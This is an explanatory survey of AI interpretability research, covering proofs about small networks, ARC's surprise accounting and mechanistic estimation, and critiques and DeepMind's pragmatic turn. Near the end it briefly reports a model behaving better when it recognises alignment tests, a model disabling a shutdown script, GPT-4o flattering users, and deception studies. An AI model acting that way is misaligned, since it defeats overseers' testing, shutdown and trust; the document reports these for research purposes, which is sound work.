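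Proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and based a proof on it. The proof ran in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. The team inspected those and found that many lacked some of the structure in the explanation, so the missing guarantees reflected a real gap in the team's understanding.

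A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for every network. The team behind that explanation had tested it by altering activations and observing the effects, but Wu and colleagues got similar effects from the same alterations in a network for which the explanation could not be true. A high guarantee is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than success in those experiments. A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation, since the earlier one contained correct observations and might have given a better result if it had been translated into a proof more carefully.

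In all this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a proof could instead be generated from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once so that a single list of features describes them all. The proof bounds how far the real activations can be from the crosscoder's version of them. If the error after one layer is at most ε, and the next layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor *K*, the error after that next layer is at most *K*ε plus whatever new error the layer introduces. With a *K* of 3, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.81 over four layers even if no layer introduces new error.

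Part of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. The proof follows the strongest feature at each neuron and bounds the effect of the others, so it works best when one feature dominates. In a small language model that writes stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the combined size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 80%, but increased the reconstruction error by 20%. The method gives meaningful bounds for a single layer of neurons, but its bounds for the whole model are still too loose to guarantee anything.

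### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

ARC funded the work on the largest-number network but doubts that guarantees of this kind will ever be practical for large networks, because it considers proof too strict a standard. A proof has to cover every way a network's parts could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behavior being explained. Most of these have no pattern, and it is very hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, the digits of π look random, and each digit seems to occur a tenth of the time, but a proof was considered out of reach when ARC made this argument in 2024.

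People nevertheless have a good reason to expect a tenth, since there are ten digits and nobody has found anything that favors one over another. ARC wants to explain networks with reasoning of this kind. In a heuristic explanation, researchers make their best estimate from the structure pointed out so far, assume by default that there is no other structure, and revise the estimate if more is found. For example, if two neurons are each active on half of all inputs, the default estimate is that both are active together on a quarter of them. If someone then notices that the second neuron has the same weights as the first with the signs reversed, the estimate falls to zero.

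Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. In InceptionV1, curve-detecting neurons in an early layer feed a later curve detector, and researchers explain how the later neuron works by the weights between them. To prove that explanation, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. In practice they assume there isn't one until somebody finds one, and ARC regards that as reasonable.

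ARC compared the two approaches on the largest-number network. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) estimated the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the right answer. He roughly followed the cubic proof, but replaced its worst-case assumptions about the error terms with estimates of their likely size. According to ARC, his estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

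A heuristic estimate can be closer to a network's true accuracy than the bound from a proof, but it can be wrong in either direction, and by a lot if the researchers have missed something important. A valid proof can understate the accuracy but never overstate it. ARC hopes to make heuristic estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, so it needs a way to tell whether a search has been thorough enough.

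### Counting surprise

ARC's answer is a score called surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a network's behavior remains once one has the explanation. The unit is the bit. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and a 1-in-1,024 event is worth 10. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

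The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that "worked out" for no apparent reason, and the surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior still is. These correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound. Proof length and tightness have different units, so it is hard to say whether a bound of 95.3% in 34 million operations is better than one of 70.2% in 2 million. Both kinds of surprise are measured in bits, so they can be added, and a lower total is better.

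ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's eight inputs feed both an upper and a lower half. Each half has seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

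Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

The first clue is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this observation adds 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so 256 TRUEs in a row have a surprise of 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

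The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the upper half has a counterpart in the lower half. In the first layer, if one input in a pair has a NOT gate, the other doesn't. In every later layer, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, so describing the NOT gates takes 15 bits, or 16 with the bit for the final gate.

The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. At the first layer, each input is the opposite of its counterpart, so their correlation is −1. If one of two matching gates is AND and the other is OR, their outputs are still opposites. If both gates are the same type, their outputs are roughly uncorrelated. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gate types, so ARC treats them as random and halves the correlation at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125. This lowers the chance that both inputs to the final OR are FALSE from 0.25 to 0.25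 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the chance that its output is TRUE rises to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17 bits.

So the pattern takes 15 bits to state and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. Its value becomes clear with the last observation, that wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating these seven matches takes 7 more bits. With both patterns, the lower half is the exact opposite of the upper half, because "not (*a* and *b*)" means the same as "(not *a*) or (not *b*)". One of the two halves is always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits. An automatic search that required a large gain at every step could have stopped at the NOT gates and never reached this explanation.

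The 23-bit explanation is a proof, unlike the earlier ones, but the best explanation of a circuit need not be a proof. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random.

### When an explanation is complete

Surprise accounting also applies to memorization. Suppose a network has memorized the results of 1,000 coin flips. Its 1,000 right answers carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A lookup table that lists the stored answer for every flip removes all of that surprise, but the table adds 1,000 bits of its own because its entries had to match the results, so the total is unchanged. If no other explanation has a lower total, ARC considers the table good enough. A lookup table would be a bad explanation of a network that had learned to recognize even numbers,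 because a description of the method would need far fewer bits. In either case, someone looking for concepts would learn almost nothing from the table.

The same score can define full understanding, which Gao left undefined. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks released as test cases, counts a network as fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits of optimization. Training applies more, but never more than the number of bits needed to store the weights.

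The reasoning is that selection can account for only a limited amount of coincidence. If training applied 1,000 bits of selection and an explanation relies on 5,000 bits of coincidence, the explanation must have missed some pattern. In the logic circuit, the two numbers match. Its designer chose the upper half at random and then made the lower half its opposite. That fixed 23 choices: seven gate types, whether there is a NOT gate in each of 15 places, and the final OR.

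Nobody knows exactly how many bits training applied to a trained network, so whether an explanation meets the standard is partly a matter of judgment. The standard is also very demanding, and the largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The definition does at least keep a brute-force check from counting as understanding. A researcher could divide a network's possible inputs into regions on which it behaves simply and check each one. But in a deep network the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

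For large networks, computers would have to find the explanations. In 2024 ARC proposed starting from a general-purpose explanation with adjustable numbers and using gradient descent to minimize its total surprise, in parallel with training the network itself. This search might not succeed. It would help if explanations were never larger than the networks they explain, but ARC gives a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a particular pattern of 250 cells might be the reason for some regularity on the grid. ARC replies that such a pattern matters only if it often appears by chance, so a search should find it using about as much computation as running the grid. ARC called this plausible but admitted that it had no strong argument for it.

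ARC has since relied more on a simpler score, which measures how close an estimate comes to the true accuracy for a given amount of computation. On this score, explanations compete directly with the ordinary method of running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes.

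## Explaining performance by estimates made without sampling

Sampling means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. If the cat network's true accuracy is 95% and a researcher tests it on 10,000 random photographs, her estimate will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. This error doesn't depend on the network's size or how well she understands it, but halving it takes four times as many photographs.

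Since 2025, ARC has considered an explanation good if it lets an algorithm predict a network's average behavior at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computation. ARC illustrates the possible gain with a program that flags a network's output only if three conditions hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network and the program shows that the conditions are independent. The chance of a flag is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately takes roughly three million samples, while measuring the rate of flags directly would take about 10¹⁸.

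### What "mechanistic" means

An estimate is mechanistic if an algorithm deduces it from the network's structure rather than generalizing from sample runs. ARC has no formal definition of the term and explains it mainly through examples.

In one example, a network takes a string of *n* bits as input. A rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0 and reveals nothing else. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 inputs it checked as 1 and all the others as 0. If *n* is 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs and the estimate is about 0.1, while for an *n* of 100 it is practically zero.

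A mechanistic estimate has to rest on the reason a network outputs 1s. A hundred 1s in a row are strong evidence that the network nearly always outputs 1, but they show only that there is some reason for it. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why. An estimator given this explanation can return 1.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to a network's parts as well as the whole. If two neurons are active together on 100 sample inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not rely on the assumption that they usually are. It also may not derive some complicated object from the network and then sample that object instead. Winer warns that his account won't give readers a complete sense of the concept.

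A mechanistic estimator may still use random numbers. Winer's example is the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. The starting estimate is 50%, because there is no reason to favor even or odd. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling gives 52%. The mechanistic estimator corrects the starting estimate only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which raises it to 50.000002%.

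The mechanistic estimate assumes that even and odd are equally common and that the result for one number is independent of the result for another. A 19th-century mathematician could not have proved either assumption. As in its heuristic explanations, ARC accepts such assumptions until someone gives an argument against them. The estimator can then take that argument into account.

### The matching sampling principle

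ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says roughly that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as good as sampling if the estimator has a suitable explanation. ARC states it with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M*(θ, *c*, *x*) | the output of a network with design *M* and weights θ |
| *c* | the context, a random part of the input that sets the question |
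| *x* | the rest of the input, also random |
| π | the explanation of the network |
| ε | the tolerance, which is smaller when the estimate must be more accurate |
| *G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) | the estimator's answer |

For a given context *c*, let *m*(*c*) be the network's average output over all *x*, and let *v*(*c*) be the variance, the average squared distance of the output from *m*(*c*). The principle says that for every design *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

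- *G* takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times;
- the average over *c* of (*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − *m*(*c*))² is at most ε² times the average over *c* of *v*(*c*);
- *G* is mechanistic.

The squared error of the estimate can be at most what sampling would have after 1/ε² runs. For the cat network, a tolerance ε of 0.01 gives 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the accuracy is 95% in every context, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Dividing this by 10,000 gives a limit of 0.00000475 on the squared error. Its square root is about 0.0022, which is the 0.2 percentage points given earlier.

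Sampling meets the first two requirements, so without the third the principle would be trivially true. The claim therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has defined. But ARC says its researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work.

The context *c* prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. In an earlier version without *c*, π could be a single number, the network's average output, and *G* could produce a perfect estimate by copying it, without any understanding. In the current version, π has to work for a question chosen at random. For the cat network, *c* might specify the breed, the lighting and the background, while *x* supplies the remaining details of the photograph. If *c* is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for π to list the answers, so it has to describe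 something the answers have in common.

ARC believes the principle because, in its view, a result that differs from a sensible default must have a cause, which the explanation can point out. Suppose a circuit of logic gates has 100 input bits, and a rough analysis suggests that it outputs a 1 50% of the time. The true figure is 49%, and sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, so their outputs are correlated. An explanation that mentions this lets the estimator correct its figure without running the circuit.

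Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so π contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator then checks all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it counts the rest as half 1s and half 0s, and still does somewhat better than sampling.

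This second case is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. When part of a network's behavior is effectively random, nobody can do much better than checking as many cases as time allows. But ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on highly structured networks, which trained networks presumably are.

The principle is that a good explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as the network develops. This algorithm may take only about as long as the training itself. If the two take equally long, explaining the network doubles the total computation.

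### Estimates for random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks whose weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of layers of neurons. Each layer has *n* neurons, where *n* is the network's width. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate the average of each output over all such inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

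The method, cumulant propagation, computes statistics of the activations, called cumulants, one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and a covariance measures how far two activations rise and fall together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

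In a small example, two independent inputs each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 computes a weighted total with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The neuron then replaces negative totals with zero, and a standard formula gives an average output of about 0.40. A second neuron, with weights 0.8 and 0.6, has the same average output. A neuron in the next layer that gives these outputs weights of 1 and −0.5 therefore has an average total of about 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

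The next cutoff at zero is harder to handle because the totals that reach it no longer follow an exact normal distribution. In a wide random network they are still nearly normal, because each total combines many small contributions. Wu and colleagues therefore start from the normal distribution and add corrections from higher-order cumulants, up to order *K*. At each cutoff, they approximate the neuron's function by a polynomial, which lets them calculate the cumulants after the cutoff from those before it.

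In a network of width *n*, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√*n*, or 1/16 at a width of 256. The formula uses successive powers of this number, so later terms soon become tiny and the algorithm can drop them. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Dropping terms that involve a neuron's variance would leave a large error at any width, so the algorithm calculates these cases more exactly.

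Higher orders make the estimate more accurate but require more computation. At a width of 256, the table of covariances has about 65,000 entries and the table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million. Wu and colleagues found a way to compress the largest table when *K* is at least 3, which reduces the running time by roughly a factor of *n*.

With that improvement, the method needs time proportional to *n*/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε², which is *n* times as long. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial in place of the cutoff at zero, if ε is small enough. The proof leaves out constant factors, so it does not show at what width the method becomes faster than sampling.

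In experiments with the ordinary cutoff, on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets that differed by a factor of ten million. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimized it for the hardware.

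The advantage was greater for rare events. Suppose an output exceeds some threshold for one input in 100 million. A researcher who samples a million inputs will probably never see this happen, so they can conclude only that it is rare. With a similar amount of arithmetic, cumulant propagation sometimes estimated probabilities this low to within 30% of the true value.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the approach to other random problems, such as estimating how many ways there are to satisfy a random logical formula. The algorithm adds one part of the formula at a time and simplifies its description of the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final answer. The estimates roughly matched or beat sampling on most of these problems, but were further behind sampling on the permanent, a quantity calculated from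 a table of numbers.

### From random to trained networks

In all these problems the explanation π is empty, because a random network has no learned structure to describe. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network begins training with random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights.

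Cumulant propagation in its current form would not be enough, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. One idea is for the explanation to list those that matter. Another is to describe the trained weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks apply again, although ARC doubts that this works in its simplest form.

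In late 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second set of weights. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He added that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth is a problem even for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the width and *K* is the order of the approximation. With 4 layers and a width of 256, *L*/*n* is 1/64, so each additional order should reduce the error a great deal. With 32 layers of the same width, *L*/*n* is 1/8, so each additional order should help less.

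*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes a public contest that ARC ran with the competition platform AIcrowd to test whether others could do better. Each entry received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average activations in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. Entrants could use any method, including sampling.

In the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers and a width of 256, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organizers changed the networks to 16 layers and a width of 1,024 to help methods like cumulant propagation. This made *L*/*n* 1/64, as in ARC's own experiment.

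*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) surveys the methods that entrants published. One team kept ARC's treatment of cumulants up to the third order and summarized the fourth-order ones by a few patterns. On 30 random networks, the resulting method's squared error in the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method. It was still about eight times the error of a sampling method that spread its inputs evenly over all directions instead of choosing them at random.

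The same team did better by combining mechanistic estimation with sampling. It calculated a mechanistic estimate for the ninth layer and used the difference between this and the sampled average there to correct the sampled result for the last layer, which lowered the final error by about 18%. Another entrant proved, for an idealized version of these networks, that no fixed choice of up to 66,048 input points with nonnegative weights could do noticeably better than the evenly spread set. Further gains would have to come from calculations that need less compute or from using information about the particular network.

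These results limit what the paper by Wu and colleagues establishes. Mechanistic estimates can beat ordinary sampling in wide, shallow random networks, but in deeper ones a well-designed sampling method was more accurate than the mechanistic methods in the survey.

### A stronger conjecture that failed

ARC also tried to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with something an algorithm could check. The squared error of sampling after *m* runs is proportional to 1/*m*, so its cumulative squared error grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose cumulative squared error stays finite. Such an estimator would be slightly better than sampling in every case. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have looked for estimators with a finite sum and hoped that these would be mechanistic.

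In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that the conjecture is very likely false. They had found estimators with a finite sum for several problems, including random logical formulas. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which they confirmed with the proof checker Lean. Extending the disproof to the main conjecture may require the additional assumption that certain computations are hard.

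Another weakness of the proposed test is that methods that sample evenly spaced inputs often have a finite sum too, even though they are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues say that the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates do as well as sampling. They consider it a small setback for the principle and a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal substitute for it. Deciding whether an estimator is mechanistic is still a matter of judgment.

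### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the success of ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers "very likely". The second, which he calls much riskier, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts its odds at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real-world data.

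The first bet is a version of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something happens that a simple calculation makes extremely unlikely, there is a reason for it. For example, a reversible circuit on *N* bits rearranges the 2ᴺ possible inputs. If a circuit made of randomly chosen gates acted like a random rearrangement, the chance that it left every input unchanged would be 1 in (2ᴺ)!, the number of possible rearrangements. For three bits that is 1 in 40,320, so someone who tried enough circuits could easily find one by luck. For ten bits the chance is so small that some structure in the circuit must be responsible, such as a second half that undoes the first.

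The reason need not be a proof. Mathematicians expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, because a short calculation from the known frequency of primes predicts it. The principle implies that if there were only finitely many, some further argument would show where the calculation went wrong.

Christiano's evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics. For example, a simulation might show billiard balls collecting on one side of the table, or a search program might succeed 99% of the time when a rough analysis predicted 1%. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their analysis to agree roughly with experiment. He thinks neural networks differ from these systems only in being far more complex.

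David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the principle dubious, though at least somewhat plausible. He also points out that mathematicians have long used informal arguments like the one about primes but have never created a formal language for them, as they have for proofs. ARC would need a language like this for a computer to search for explanations. The matching sampling principle partly avoids this difficulty because researchers can judge an explanation by the estimates it makes possible, though they still have to decide what form the explanation should take.

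The historical record supports the second bet less well. People found both the phenomena of mathematics and their explanations by hand. Gradient descent finds the much more complex behavior of neural networks, and Christiano hopes it can also find the explanations. But gradient descent relies on the loss, and researchers do not yet have an equally usable score for explanations of trained networks, or a format for them. Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks, including those in AlgZoo.

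### Facts about the world

Matolcsi's main objection concerns what he calls empirical regularities, facts that a network learned from data and that nothing inside it explains further. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2 continues with "Obama" because a man named Barack Obama became president of the United States, for reasons that lie in politics and history. An explanation of GPT-2 cannot include all of this, so it has to accept "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" as a brute fact.

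Once an explanation may include brute facts, it is hard to say which ones to allow. Someone could count it as a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, but that is the kind of behavior ARC wants to explain.

Another risk is that the search finds explanations that go beyond what the model learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. If ARC's scoring rewarded such improvements, the search could end up rediscovering Newton's physics, which played no part in the model's computation. It might use far more computation than training did and never explain the behavior that matters. When Matolcsi left, ARC planned to design a score that would direct the search toward the right questions, but he did not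 think anyone knew how to do this.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had become clearer. ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, where a known procedure generates the inputs. ARC had once been willing to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about chess, but now thinks an estimator should be able to derive the queen's value from the rules and the players' programs.

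Brute facts are necessary only when the inputs come from an unknown source, such as human writing. ARC plans to learn facts about that source, take them as given, and derive the network's performance from them. The facts should be as simple as possible. "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because it refers to everything the model does. A method that favors simple facts would therefore have to derive the good behavior from the model's computation instead of taking it as given.

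Christiano treats tools outside the network the same way. Matolcsi had asked how an explanation of the weights could account for a model that succeeds by using a calculator or searching the internet. Under the new plan, "the calculator gives correct results" is another fact to learn from data.

Winer explains why ARC allows sampling from the world's data but not inside the network. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so someone has to count. He considers counting safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to look good to people, and perhaps to deceive them, the way training has shaped the model.

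Even with real data, a mechanistic calculation can make better use of the samples than averaging the network's outputs. Suppose a simple network outputs 1 for anyone taller than 190 cm and 0 for everyone else, and a researcher wants its average output for a population. She knows heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 cm, but not that the average is 176 cm. The true answer is 2.3%. If she measures 100 people and counts the tall ones, her estimate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. If she instead uses the same measurements to estimate the average height, then calculates the share above 190 cm, the typical error is about 0.5 points. The gain depends on knowing the shape of the distribution, which is much harder for text than for heights.

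The reply works better for "Obama" than for gravity, because a preference for simple facts could favor a single law of gravity over separate facts about apples and the Moon. Christiano wants the search to learn roughly the same facts as the model, by a similar training method, so the search should stop at about the same point. He concedes that deciding which facts about the data to learn is still a problem of allocating effort, and that ARC has given it less attention than the computational part. He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail earlier, when trying to explain networks in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter. ARC has not yet tested the plan for real-world data, because it first needs a way to explain trained networks in those simpler settings.

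### Structure that the weights hide

Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but no efficient observer can learn anything else about the original from the new code. A neural network is a program too, so if its weights were obfuscated this way, studying them would reveal no more than running the network would, and mechanistic analysis would be hopeless.

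Obfuscation is consistent with the basic form of the matching sampling principle, because a short explanation could still describe the program as it was before the rewriting. But nobody could find that explanation from the finished weights, so the objection applies to Christiano's second bet.

Winer answers that the explainer must follow the training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. The "train and explain" version of the principle allows this because the explaining algorithm has access to the same random choices as the training algorithm. If training included a step that scrambled the weights, the explainer would have access to the weights from before that step.

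A related idea is to explain a network by describing a process that would produce it. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of the games, the training procedure and the random numbers it used determine AlphaZero completely, and a short program can contain the rules and the procedure. But running that program means repeating the whole training. Winer, who calls ARC's thinking in this area half-baked, suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

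Under this answer, a developer could build an explanation while training its own model, but an outsider with only the finished weights could not rely on finding one.

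## The view that approximate descriptions of concepts are enough

ARC is willing to give up readability to keep its explanations precise. Other researchers want descriptions that people can read and use, and they accept that these will be incomplete and sometimes wrong.

### The argument from size

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, that an exact explanation of a large model would be too long to use. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short text could capture the model's behavior, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains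 a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

Leaving out rare cases can make an explanation shorter, but Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the risks are often in those cases. "It brakes for pedestrians" could describe a driving system correctly on almost every street and still omit how the system responds to a person carrying a large mirror.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a poor record. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's answer, but in one test they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those neurons explained less of the performance when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks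 and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule.

This is a strong argument against a single short explanation of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behavior, such as the nine-connection circuit for closing a string, or a very long explanation that people consult a page at a time. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because even a good explanation of one behavior can leave out its exceptions.

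In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) of Stanford University replies to this general kind of skepticism, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He writes that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up trying to understand living things. If current methods fail, he thinks researchers should look for better ones.

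Full access to a network spares researchers many of a biologist's difficulties, but it doesn't make the explanation any shorter. Much of biology also consists of generalizations with exceptions, so the comparison with biology supports approximate explanations at least as well as exact ones. Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed to identify a circuit to fix it.

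### The pragmatic position

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, and in December it announced that it had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it tried to make them rebuild activations more accurately with the same number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the December announcement, Nanda said he had learned little from this. Perfect rebuilding would have been valuable, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible.

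The team learned more when it used sparse autoencoders for specific tasks. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but the classifier mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that are active when a prompt names a person or place the model can recall facts about. Researchers who altered these features could make the model invent facts about unknown names or refuse to answer simple questions about familiar ones.

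Another result that influenced the team came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a matching prompt about talking to a real user, and took the difference, a list of numbers called a steering vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations while the model ran, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of what the vector stood for, yet features from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The 8% figure is approximate because changing a model's activations can have side effects.

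*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging all methods by proxy tasks. A proxy task has a measurable outcome, and success at it should be evidence of progress toward a larger goal that researchers cannot yet test directly. In one task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. In another, researchers look for a small change to a prompt that stops a model from behaving deceptively.

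The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its activations.

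A proxy task can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result but not for guiding research. The DeepMind team still considers ambitious reverse-engineering a reasonable bet, but thinks it should have to show results on the same tasks.

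How approximate an explanation can be depends on whether its errors are independent. In a summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, the goal is to pick up "90% of the concepts it is using 90% of the time" and fill the gaps with other techniques. If a method has a 90% chance of noticing a concept on each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is one in ten billion. But if the concept is among the 10% that the method never notices, more checks won't help.

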